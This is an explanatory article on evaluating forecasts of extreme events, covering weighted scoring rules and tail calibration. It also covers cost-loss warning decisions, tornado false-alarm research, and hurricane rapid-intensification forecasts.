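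A judge can also choose the cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. Lerch and colleagues consider this sound for checking a forecaster's calibration, but competing forecasters can exploit it. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) gives an example in which an agency compares two rain forecasting systems by squared error. Suppose it scores only the hours for which at least one system forecast 20 mm or more. System A forecasts 5 mm, and the people who run system B expect 13 mm. The hour isn't scored if they report 13, but it is if they report 20, and they then expect a smaller squared error than A's because 13 is closer to 20 than to 5. If only A's forecasts determined which hours count, A's operators could forecast 19.9 mm whenever they expected more, and the agency would have nothing to compare.

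### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

A judge can avoid the problem by putting the weight on thresholds. The CRPS adds up the Brier score over all thresholds z, and the *threshold-weighted CRPS* gives each threshold a weight of its own:

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. To concentrate on values above r, the judge sets w to 1 above r and 0 below. The weights are the same whatever happens, so the total is a sum of Brier scores and remains proper. Every day counts, including ordinary days, when forecasters pay for any probability they put above r. The calculation is simple: raise every value below r to r, in both the forecast and the outcome, and compute the ordinary CRPS.

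In the hospital's worse week, an honest forecaster gives the true 20% chance of a surge, while an alarmist says every morning that a surge is certain. On overflow days alone, the alarmist has the better (lower) expected CRPS, about 15 compared with 69 for the honest forecaster. The threshold-weighted CRPS above 150, averaged over all days, favors the honest forecaster, at about 9 compared with 31 for the alarmist.

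The *censored likelihood score* adapts the logarithmic score in a similar way. For a forecast with density f and weights between 0 and 1, it is

−w(y) × ln f(y) − (1 − w(y)) × ln(1 − ∫ w(z) × f(z) dz).

If w is 1 above r and 0 below, an outcome above r gets the ordinary logarithmic score, −ln f(y). An outcome below r gets −ln F(r), which depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to staying below r. In the simulation, both scores rank the three forecasters correctly when r is 1.64, the level that 5% of outcomes exceed:

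| Forecaster | CRPS, largest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases | Censored likelihood score, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.96 | 0.018 | 0.164 |
| Uninformed | 1.48 | 0.019 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 0.79 | 0.575 | 2.205 |

The threshold-weighted CRPS heavily penalizes the extremist but barely separates the ideal forecaster from the uninformed one. The gap widens slightly, to 0.053 against 0.062, if the weight rises gradually around 1.64 instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Another variant of the CRPS weights quantile levels, but Biegert and colleagues consider it less useful because it emphasizes parts of the forecast distribution rather than particular outcomes.

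Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. One quarter ahead, a model with time-varying coefficients and volatility had a better CRPS over all quarters than a simpler model with constant volatility, 0.143 against 0.167. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, the simpler model appeared better, 0.214 against 0.236. All four models compared also seemed to forecast those quarters worse one quarter ahead than four quarters ahead, which makes little sense. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, the time-varying model was again better, 0.018 against 0.026.

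### Comparing point forecasts on extremes

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to do the same for point forecasts. Taggart found one by splitting squared error into two parts at a level a. For a forecast x and an outcome y, the upper part is

(y − a)₊² − (x − a)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − a)₊,

where the subscript + replaces negative numbers with 0. The lower part is the rest of (x − y)².

The split makes sense if squared error measures the regret of many users. Suppose that each user acts when the forecast is above a personal threshold θ. Users regret relying on the forecast only if θ lies between the forecast and the outcome, and the regret is 2|y − θ|. Adding this up over all thresholds gives (x − y)², and adding it up over the thresholds above a gives the upper part. With a at the hospital's capacity of 150, the split looks like this:

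| Forecast | Arrivals | Squared error | Part below 150 | Part above 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 120 | 220 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 4,900 |
| 220 | 100 | 14,400 | 2,500 | 11,900 |
| 220 | 200 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The upper part penalizes false alarms heavily, so exaggerating doesn't improve the expected score. Each part, like squared error itself, is a consistent scoring function for the mean. The same method works for quantile forecasts. The judge raises every forecast and outcome below a to a, then computes the pinball loss.

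However, the upper part is the same for all forecasts at or below a. The hospital's mean forecast is 105 in the better week and 120 in the worse one, so with a at 150 the upper part does not reward forecasts that distinguish the two weeks. The judge has to set a within the range where the forecasts vary, even if the level that matters to the hospital is higher.

Splitting a score by range of values can reveal differences between forecasters that the total score does not show. In Taggart's example with simulated data, two systems have nearly equal mean squared errors, but one is better below 10 and the other above it. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) cites a real case in which a threshold-weighted squared error showed that meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did.

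### When ordinary scores distinguish forecasts better

A proper weighted score ranks the true distribution first on average, but with a limited number of cases, a difference in scores could be luck. The usual check is the *Diebold-Mariano test*, which divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by its standard error. Lerch and colleagues asked whether weighted scores make this test better at detecting the superior forecast.

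The *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, a theorem from 1933, suggests that they often don't. Suppose that a sample came from one of two distributions, with densities f₀ and f₁. Among all tests that wrongly reject f₀ equally often, the one most likely to detect f₁ adds up

ln f₁(y) − ln f₀(y)

over the sample and compares the sum with a cut-off. This sum is the difference between the two forecasts' total logarithmic scores. If one of the forecasts is exactly right, the ordinary logarithmic score therefore uses the data about as well as any score can. A weighted score discards what ordinary days reveal about which forecast is right. In a simulation that compared a normal distribution with a fatter-tailed one of the same mean and variance, the test based on the ordinary logarithmic score had much more power than those based on weighted scores when the threshold was far out in the tail.

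The lemma no longer applies when neither forecast is exactly right, as is usual in practice. Lerch and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation designed to favour weighted scores, using samples of 100 and forecasts that differed only above zero. In one scenario, the true distribution was normal and the better forecast had the lighter tail. As the threshold rose, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score detected the better forecast more often, but a third weighted score, which counts only the cases above the threshold, detected it less and less often at high thresholds. In the other scenario, the true distribution and the better forecast both had fat tails. As the threshold rose, all three scores detected the better forecast less and less often, and the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score increasingly favoured the worse one.

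Very few observations, if any, lie above a very high threshold. If there are none, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score depend only on how much probability each forecaster put above the threshold. The forecaster who put the least there gets the best score, even if that understates the risk. Scoring forecasts only on the disasters that occurred has the opposite effect and rewards exaggeration.

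Weighted scores are most useful when both forecasts are imperfect, each does better in a different range, and the record contains plenty of events above the threshold. For example, financial conditions improved Ortiz and Rodrigo's growth forecasts at the low quantiles, but the gain hardly showed in the total score.

### Tails that no score can separate

Scores assess the far tail poorly, even with unlimited data. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, for any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. The only condition is that the allowed forecasts include a distribution with a heavier tail than the true one.

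The proof takes the true distribution G and mixes in a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution F. For a proper score, the mixture's expected score is worse than G's by at most

λ/(1 − λ) × (the expected score of G minus that of F, when F is the truth).

This shrinks to zero as λ does. But for any λ > 0, the heavier component eventually dominates the tail, so the mixture has the tail exponent of F.

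For example, suppose that the second invented hospital's excesses over 150 have a tail shape of 0, and a forecaster gives a weight of one in a thousand to a shape of 0.4. The whole forecast then has a tail shape of 0.4. Its probability of more than 1,146 arrivals is 1 in 100 million, while the true probability is about 5 in 10²⁴. Yet its expected CRPS is worse than the true distribution's by less than a billionth of a patient.

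A forecast with the wrong tail shape can still be almost exactly right about the worst day in ten years, so someone planning for that day can ignore the error. The error matters when forecasters use the tail shape to extrapolate beyond the record. Expected shortfall can be scored if the forecaster also reports a quantile, but Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite number of extra figures makes it possible to score the tail shape. High quantiles and expected shortfall are easier to score and are usually what people need.

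### Tail calibration as a separate check

Allen, Koh and colleagues extended the negative result to judges who use several scores at once. Their *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2025) proposes checking calibration in the tail directly, which involves two questions. The first is whether the outcome exceeds a high threshold t as often as forecast. This is measured by the *occurrence ratio*, the number of exceedances divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. Over the invented hospital's 1,000 mornings, these probabilities add up to 62. If 93 overflows occurred, the ratio would be 1.5, and the forecasts would have understated the risk.

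The second question is whether the exceedances are as large as forecast. For each outcome y above t, the judge computes

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the position of the outcome within the part of the forecast distribution above t. For the hospital, with t at 150, a day with 220 arrivals has a z of about 0.73, because 73% of the forecast's probability above 150 lies below 220. If the forecasts are right, the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the forecast tails are too light.

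Allen and colleagues combine the two checks in one plot. For each u between 0 and 1, they divide the number of exceedances with z ≤ u by the sum of the forecast exceedance probabilities. If the forecasts are calibrated in the tail, the curve follows the diagonal. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster who gives a tenth of the right probability to every level above 150 gets the relative sizes of overflows right but expects far too few of them.

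They tested the method on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They started from the ECMWF ensemble of 51 forecasts and set thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of rainfall. The raw ensemble was badly miscalibrated in the tail, and more so at higher thresholds. They corrected it statistically with a logistic distribution and, separately, with a *generalized extreme value distribution*, whose tail can be fatter. Both corrected versions were much better calibrated overall, but the logistic version's tail was much too light for heavy rain. The extreme-value version was calibrated both overall and in the tail.

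Judged by the CRPS alone, the logistic version was about 1% better. Formal tests found some evidence against the extreme-value version's forecasts of the size of exceedances at 5 and 10 mm, and weaker evidence against its forecasts of their frequency at 15 mm. But the tests probably overstate the evidence against every method, because they treat all cases as independent even though one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations.

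Neither ordinary calibration nor tail calibration can replace scores, because a forecaster who issues the hospital's long-run distribution every morning passes both checks. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the checks within groups of cases, such as mornings with many positive flu tests and mornings with few. A forecaster who ignores the tests would then fail. They also noted in 2025 that no method existed for recalibrating the tails of a finished forecast. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) has since taken up that problem.

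### Training on the tail

Developers can also use weighted scores to train a model. With enough data and a model that can represent the true distribution, every strictly proper score leads to the same forecast, so weighting makes no difference. Weighting matters when the model is too simple, because the model then has to fit some parts of the distribution at the expense of others. For example, a forecaster might fit a single normal distribution to the hospital's arrivals in the better week, when the chance of a surge is 5%. A normal distribution that gives the right chances of more than 150 and more than 250 arrivals has a median of about 5 patients, while the true median is 101.

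Wessel, Ferro and colleagues found a milder version of this in their UK wind forecasts, and call it the body-tail trade-off. Training a linear model on the threshold-weighted CRPS improved its forecasts of extreme winds but worsened those of ordinary winds. They reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary winds by training on a mixture of the weighted and ordinary scores, or by averaging the forecasts of two separately trained models.

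More flexible models may avoid most of the trade-off. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) forecasts winter winds at Dutch weather stations two days ahead, using a smooth weight with a shape tuned to balance strong and ordinary winds. Linear models still showed a strong trade-off, but the best neural networks improved on extreme winds without getting significantly worse elsewhere. The best weight differed between models, so developers can't simply copy one from another study.

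In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to forecast UK winds three days ahead, adding one of two penalties to the CRPS. One was the threshold-weighted CRPS above 12.5 metres per second, a speed that about 2.5% of winds exceed. The other penalised tail miscalibration directly. The table compares both with training on the CRPS alone, at the same penalty strength throughout.

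| Model | Penalty | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.1% worse | 14% worse | 45% better |
| Linear | Tail miscalibration | 4.8% worse | 187% worse | 65% better |
| Neural network, fixed distribution | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.1% worse | 10% better | 49% better |
| Neural network, fixed distribution | Tail miscalibration | 0.1% worse | 16% worse | 2% better |
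| Generative neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.2% worse | 1% better | 49% better |
| Generative neural network | Tail miscalibration | 1.0% worse | 42% worse | 57% better |

The threshold-weighted CRPS gave the better trade-off, nearly halving tail miscalibration in all three models while barely worsening the overall score. The tail-miscalibration penalty improved tail calibration more in two of the models, but it worsened forecasts more on ordinary days. The 187% deterioration in the linear model's overall calibration is large in relative terms because the model was already well calibrated overall. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration deteriorated.

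Neither penalty made the forecasts of strong winds much more informative. Training with the threshold-weighted CRPS improved that score by only 0.1% to 0.4% on new data. The models gave better-calibrated probabilities for strong winds, but they were hardly better at predicting which days would have them.

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues also trained each type of neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 networks with a fixed distribution had nearly identical CRPS values and overall calibration, but in the tail some were reasonably well calibrated and others were badly off. A developer who trains one network and checks only its CRPS therefore can't tell whether its tail is well calibrated. Both penalties made the tails of the 100 networks much more alike. They helped most where the original tail was worst, and slightly harmed some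 networks whose tails were already good.

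## From a probability to a warning

Even with a perfectly calibrated forecast of a 19% chance of overflow, the manager of the hypothetical hospital also needs to know what extra staff cost and how much harm they would prevent before deciding whether to call them in.

Suppose that calling in staff costs C, and that an overflow costs L if the hospital is unprepared and nothing extra if it is prepared. On a morning when the chance of overflow is p, a manager who calls in staff pays C for certain. One who doesn't pays L with probability p, or pL on average. Calling in staff is therefore cheaper on average when

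p > C/L.

Meteorologists call this the *cost-loss* model and have used it since at least the 1920s. If extra staff prevent only part of the harm, L is the part they prevent.

If calling in staff costs a tenth of what an unprepared overflow costs, the cut-off is 10%. The manager should call them in on a morning with a 19% chance of overflow but not on one with a 5% chance. Warning when the probability of overflow is above 10% is the same as warning when the 90% quantile is above 150, so the costs also determine which quantile to watch. A manager who couldn't survive a single large loss should act at a lower probability than C/L, because the rule is based only on the long-run average cost.

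### What a forecast is worth

If calling in staff costs 1 unit, an unprepared overflow costs 10. Over the hospital's 1,000 mornings, 62 of which bring an overflow, never calling in staff costs 620 and always calling them in costs 1,000. Calling them in only on the 100 riskier mornings costs 100, plus 430 for the 43 overflows on other mornings, for a total of 530. A perfect forecast would reduce the total to 62. Compared with never calling in staff, the warnings save 90 of the 558 that a perfect forecast would save, or 16%.

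This share is the *relative economic value* of a forecast, which Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, used to assess weather forecasts. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, b for the base rate and r for the user's cost-loss ratio C/L, it is

V = [min(r, b) − F × r × (1 − b) + H × b × (1 − r) − b] / [min(r, b) − b × r].

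The maximum value is H − F, the Peirce skill score, and it goes to a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. For the hospital's warnings, that maximum is 0.22.

The chance of overflow is 19% after a warning and 4.8% without one, so a yes-or-no warning helps only users whose cost-loss ratio lies between those values. Users with lower ratios should prepare every morning, and those with higher ratios should never prepare. A probability forecast lets each user apply their own cut-off.

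The difference is large for real forecasts. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* examines five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A single ECMWF run, used as a yes-or-no forecast, gave users with a cost–loss ratio near 0.3 about 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but gave no benefit to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from the ECMWF ensemble were worth more to every user, as long as each chose a suitable cut-off. When all users had the same cut-off, the probabilities helped only some of them.

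Part of the ensemble's advantage is that its spread shows on which days the forecast is less certain, information the single run lacks. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* finds that some users gain nothing from the single run even after forecasters convert it into probabilities.

Forecasts of rarer events benefit users with low cost-loss ratios. Richardson's forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain, which fell on 2% of occasions, had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but users with a ratio near 0.02 got about 60% of the benefit of a perfect forecast. The score measures the total benefit to users spread evenly over all ratios from 0 to 1, most of whom have little use for warnings of a 2% event. Real ratios seem to be low. Richardson cites studies with estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02–0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Users with low ratios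 also need finer probabilities. For a 1% event, they could benefit from an ensemble of several hundred forecasts, though 50 would be plenty for most other purposes.

The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. For example, a manager who applied it to probabilities from a classifier trained on rebalanced data would call in staff nearly every day. Users can compensate for poor calibration by choosing the cut-off that worked best in the past, but CAWCR warns that this cut-off may do worse in future if the record was short or conditions change.

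### Why most warnings of rare events are false alarms

When an event happens on 1% of days, a warning system with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a precision of only about 15%. Over 10,000 days, it warns of 90 of the 100 events and gives 495 false alarms on the other 9,900 days, so 90 of its 585 warnings are correct.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the warning, the odds of an event are 1 to 99. A warning multiplies them by H/F, here 90/5 = 18, which gives 18 to 99. For half of all warnings to be right, H/F would have to be 99, so with a hit rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

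Whether 15% is good enough depends on the user. With the hospital's cost-loss ratio of 10%, acting on these warnings costs 585 and the ten missed events cost another 100, for a total of 685, compared with 1,000 for never acting. The system saves about a third even though five in six warnings are false alarms. If acting cost a fifth of the loss, the warnings would cost more than they saved, and the manager would do better to ignore them.

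### Warning earlier

Forecasts usually get less accurate as lead time increases, so earlier warnings miss more events or raise more false alarms. Suppose that five days ahead, the system can keep its 90% hit rate only by raising its false-alarm rate to 20%. It then gives 2,070 warnings in 10,000 days, and an event follows only 4.3% of them. If the manager called in staff each time at the usual price, the total cost would be 2,170, more than twice the cost of never acting.

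But acting early is often cheaper. If changing the rota five days ahead costs 0.3 instead of 1, the total cost is 721, close to the 685 for the one-day warnings. A hospital can also combine early and late warnings, asking staff to be available when the early forecast shows a modest risk and calling them in only if the later forecast confirms it. Forecasting earlier may also reduce accuracy only slightly, as it did for the crowding forecasts at the Nordic emergency department.

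Tornado warnings show the difference between improving a forecast and moving the cut-off for issuing a warning. According to LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), the average lead time in the United States rose from about 5 to 13 minutes between 1986 and 2004, and the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 25% to 75%. The share of warnings that were false alarms fell over the same period, so the forecasts must have improved. Since 2012, all three measures have fallen together. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, attribute this to a greater emphasis on avoiding false alarms.

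### Do false alarms cost lives?

The cost-loss model assumes that people respond to the hundredth warning as they did to the first. But about three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that repeated false alarms make people stop listening.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared areas by false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed, holding other factors constant. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. This effect was about as large as that of lead time. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing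 more tornadoes to issue fewer false alarms.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 severe weather events. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio, the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 40% lower. The study didn't observe what people did when they heard a warning, so some other difference between areas could explain the result.

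However, people didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the false alarm ratio in most of these areas was above 50%. The actual ratio didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were, and their impression didn't predict whether they acted. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who hadn't noticed them. Only 11% of the sample responded, and the interviews covered only 17 counties, so a few unusual counties could have produced the pattern.

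Lim and colleagues found no such pattern in four online surveys of about 4,100 adults in the south-eastern United States. The average false-alarm ratio in the respondents' counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived where no tornado had followed any warning in five years. Neither the ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely both notice the errors and respond. These answers relied on memory, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent storm.

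The tornado studies therefore don't settle whether false alarms reduce sheltering. Even if they do, a high false-alarm ratio can be right for tornadoes, because a few minutes in a basement is a small loss compared with a life.

### Decisions with and without probabilities

Laboratory experiments can vary the forecast while keeping everything else the same. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, asked 284 students to manage a town's road maintenance through a simulated winter of 120 days. Each day, the students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. To minimize expected cost, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing exceeded about 17%. They earned small cash prizes for good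 results. LeClerc's dissertation describes experiments of this kind in detail.

One group saw only the temperature. A second also saw advice on whether to salt, which followed the 17% cut-off exactly. The other two saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F for half the winter and 6.5°F for the other half. The table shows how much more, on average, the decisions of students who saw the better forecasts first cost per day than following the best rule.

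| Forecast | Extra cost, better forecasts | Extra cost, worse forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Students given probabilities made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. Following the advice every day would have eliminated the extra cost, but students given advice did little better than those without it. In the half of the winter with better forecasts, about 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students followed the advice for only about three days. In a second experiment, explaining the arithmetic behind the advice did not reduce the average cost of students' decisions, but in a third, giving them both the advice and the probability did.

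Among students who saw the worse forecasts first, however, the type of forecast made no significant difference. Students found it hard to choose a cut-off. Only 2 of the 155 who saw probabilities described anything like comparing the cost with the penalty. Those who named a cut-off put it at about 30%, nearly twice the best one. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw percentages failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature.

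This weakness is most serious for rare, costly events. In another of LeClerc's experiments, with 286 students, a plunge to 0°F or below called for a special salt at $2,000, with a penalty of $12,000 for not using it. The cut-off was again 17%. Each student faced one night with a real risk of such a plunge. A third of the students saw how much higher the odds were than on a typical winter night. This is the share in each group who bought the special salt:

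| Chance of 0°F or below | Temperature only | With percentage | With odds relative to a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (not worth buying) | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

Here the plain temperature led to much better decisions than the percentage. A forecast of 2°F looks alarming, whereas a 31% chance apparently sounds like something that probably won't happen. The relative odds prompted the most action, including on the night when the special salt wasn't worth buying. Each cell contains only about 24 students, each making a single decision, but at the higher probabilities the gap between the first two columns is too wide to be due to chance.

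Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, studied a simpler game with a much more common event. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay to avoid a risk of losing 100 tokens. The price was 25 tokens for some groups and 75 for others, and the chance of a loss averaged 50%. Without a forecast, most students paid when the price was 25 and gambled when it was 75, which is the best choice for someone who knows only the average chance.

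The forecast was mainly useful for showing students when to break the habit. Students who saw the probability broke it on 88% to 94% of the rounds when they should have, compared with 62% to 68% for those who saw only a recommendation. Recommendations were somewhat better at keeping students to the habit when it was right. Showing students both kept most of the advantage of each.

Forecasts that turned out wrong reduced trust. After adjusting for practice, each earlier error lowered the odds that a student would break the habit when the forecast called for it, by about 5% when forecasts gave probabilities and 9% when they gave only a recommendation. Bolton and Katok count both missed events and false alarms as errors, so these estimates combine their effects.

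A forecaster worried about trust could raise the cut-off and warn less often. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested this with 354 students in a road-salting task where the best cut-off was 20%. Advice to salt at a 10% chance gave the most false alarms and led to the worst decisions. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance, but it only lowered the share of false alarms from 64% to 60%. Adding the probability to the advice reduced the expected cost from $1,050 a day to $991 and made students more likely to comply.

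### When a single number is better

If users can't set a cut-off, a forecaster who knows their costs can set it for them, ideally showing the probability alongside the advice. A single-value forecast can also work as a warning if it ranks days correctly by risk, as the mean does in the invented hospital. The probability of overflow there passes 10% when the mean passes about 110, so a manager who calls in staff above that mean does so on the same mornings as one who uses a 10% cut-off.

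A single number is also the natural forecast when the response scales with the amount. An energy company that has to promise tomorrow's wind power in advance needs a quantity, and so does a hospital deciding how many nurses to schedule. Smet (2011) describes the best choice when costs rise in proportion to the error. If each unit of excess costs a and each unit of shortfall costs s, the company or hospital should plan for the level that the outcome exceeds with probability

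a / (a + s).

If being one patient short costs the hospital as much as having staff for one patient too many, the staffing level with the lowest expected cost is the median of the forecast distribution. If being short costs nine times as much, it is the 90% quantile. The hospital should then schedule staff for about 116 patients in the week when the chance of a surge is 5%, and for 200 in the week when it is 20%.

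## Hurricanes and influenza, where both kinds of forecast are issued

The U.S. National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts a storm's wind speed, and its statistical tools estimate the chance that the winds will strengthen suddenly. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects forecasts of both the number of influenza hospital admissions and the chance that admissions will rise sharply.

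### The hurricane forecast in knots

*Rapid intensification* is a gain of at least 30 knots (35 mph) in a storm's maximum sustained wind within 24 hours. *Operational Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification at the National Hurricane Center* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2021) reports it in 6.8% of 24-hour periods in the Atlantic and 8.6% in the eastern North Pacific between 1989 and 2019. The periods start every six hours and overlap, so one long spell of strengthening counts several times, and the percentages include both the start of rapid intensification and its continuation.

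Every six hours, an NHC forecaster issues a storm's expected maximum wind for eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. The forecaster starts from many models, some of which solve the physical equations of the atmosphere. Others, such as SHIPS, use statistical relationships between past changes in storm strength and conditions such as ocean heat and wind shear (the change in wind with height). *Consensus* models average several of the others. After the season, the NHC compares the forecasts with its best estimate of each storm's actual winds and reports the mean absolute error.

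The median gain is the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error, and it reaches 30 knots only when the chance of rapid intensification reaches 50%. Suppose a storm has a 70% chance of gaining about 10 knots and a 30% chance of gaining about 40, with a standard deviation of 8 knots in either case. The chance of rapid intensification is 27%, but the median gain is about 15 knots. A forecaster who minimizes absolute error will therefore leave many real risks of rapid intensification out of the forecast in knots.

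According to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the average error of official intensity forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025 was 9.2 knots one day ahead and 15.8 knots three days ahead, compared with 7.3 and 10.9 over the previous five years. Much of the increase occurred because the storms were harder to forecast. The three-day error of a baseline that uses only climatology and persistence rose by 65%, compared with 45% for the official forecast. In the eastern North Pacific, the official errors at the same lead times were 7.4 and 10.5 knots, both below the five-year average.

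Errors are much larger when storms strengthen rapidly. The government's hurricane research programme measures these errors over cases in which rapid intensification either happened or was forecast by at least one model in the NHC's consensus. DeMaria and colleagues explain that scoring only the cases in which it happened would favour models that forecast it constantly. The consensus had an average one-day error in these cases of 26 knots in 2015–2017 and 19 knots in 2018–2020, compared with about 10 knots over all forecasts.

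### The probability of rapid intensification

In the early 1990s, SHIPS never forecast rapid intensification in the Atlantic. The leading physics-based hurricane model predicted about 20% of cases, but about 90% of its forecasts of rapid intensification were wrong. Researchers therefore began to treat it as a classification problem. Their first tool, the SHIPS Rapid Intensification Index, came into use in 2001. It gave each storm a score for each condition, such as 1 for 2 knots of wind shear and 0 for 30 knots, and looked up how often storms with similar scores had intensified rapidly. Since 2016, the index has averaged three statistical methods and covered eight rates of strengthening, from 20 knots in 12 hours to 65 knots in 72 hours.

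A newer tool, DTOPS, uses logistic regression to convert five models' forecasts of strengthening into a probability. Four of the models supply the forecast change in wind speed and the fifth supplies the forecast change in the storm's minimum pressure. DTOPS also uses the storm's current strength and latitude. With b₀ as a constant and each predictor x measured in standard deviations from its average, the formula is

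P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))).

In the Atlantic version, b₀ is −3.94, so a storm with average values for every predictor has a 1.9% chance of rapid intensification. If GFS, the American global model, forecasts strengthening one standard deviation above average and the other predictors stay average, the chance rises to 6.9%. GFS has the largest coefficient of the five models, although its forecasts in knots predicted only 1% of Atlantic rapid intensification cases in 2016–2020. Its point forecast contained information about the risk but almost never reached the 30-knot threshold, much as the mean in the invented hospital example ranks mornings correctly while staying below capacity.

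### Which warned better?

DeMaria and colleagues score the two forecasts differently. For the forecast in knots, they report the hit rate, which is the share of actual 30-knot rises that were forecast, and the precision, which is the share of forecast rises that occurred. In 2016–2020, the official forecast had a hit rate of 14% and a precision of 68% in the Atlantic, and 35% and 69% in the eastern North Pacific. For the probabilities, they report a Brier skill score relative to always forecasting the long-run frequency.

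These figures allow a rough comparison on one scale if the official forecast is treated as a probability. A "yes" can count as 100% and a "no" as 0%. A more generous reading replaces each answer with how often rapid intensification followed it. The first two columns below follow from the published hit rates, precision and base rates.

| Brier skill score, 2016–2020 | Official forecast, read as 100% or 0% | Official forecast, read generously | Rapid Intensification Index |
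|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.15–0.20 |
| Eastern North Pacific | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20–0.25 |

The index was clearly more informative in the Atlantic, but in the eastern North Pacific most of its advantage came from being stated as a probability. The comparison still understates how informative the official forecast is, because it treats a forecast gain of 25 knots the same as no gain. The two forecasts also aren't fully independent, since NHC forecasters see the index before they write their own.

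The index has been unreliable in quiet periods. Its Brier skill score in the Atlantic was generally negative in the five-year samples of the early 2010s, partly because the 2011 and 2013 seasons had only one case in total, and forecasting the long-run frequency scores very well when cases are that rare. The index also rarely gives a probability above 50%, and when the average of its three methods exceeded 40% in 2016–2020, rapid intensification happened more often than forecast. In 2018–2020, DTOPS had the best skill score at four of the eight rates in the Atlantic and six in the eastern North Pacific, but the worst at two of the Atlantic rates. NOAA (2025) reports that an average of DTOPS and the index, in use since before the 2024 season, is more skilful than either.

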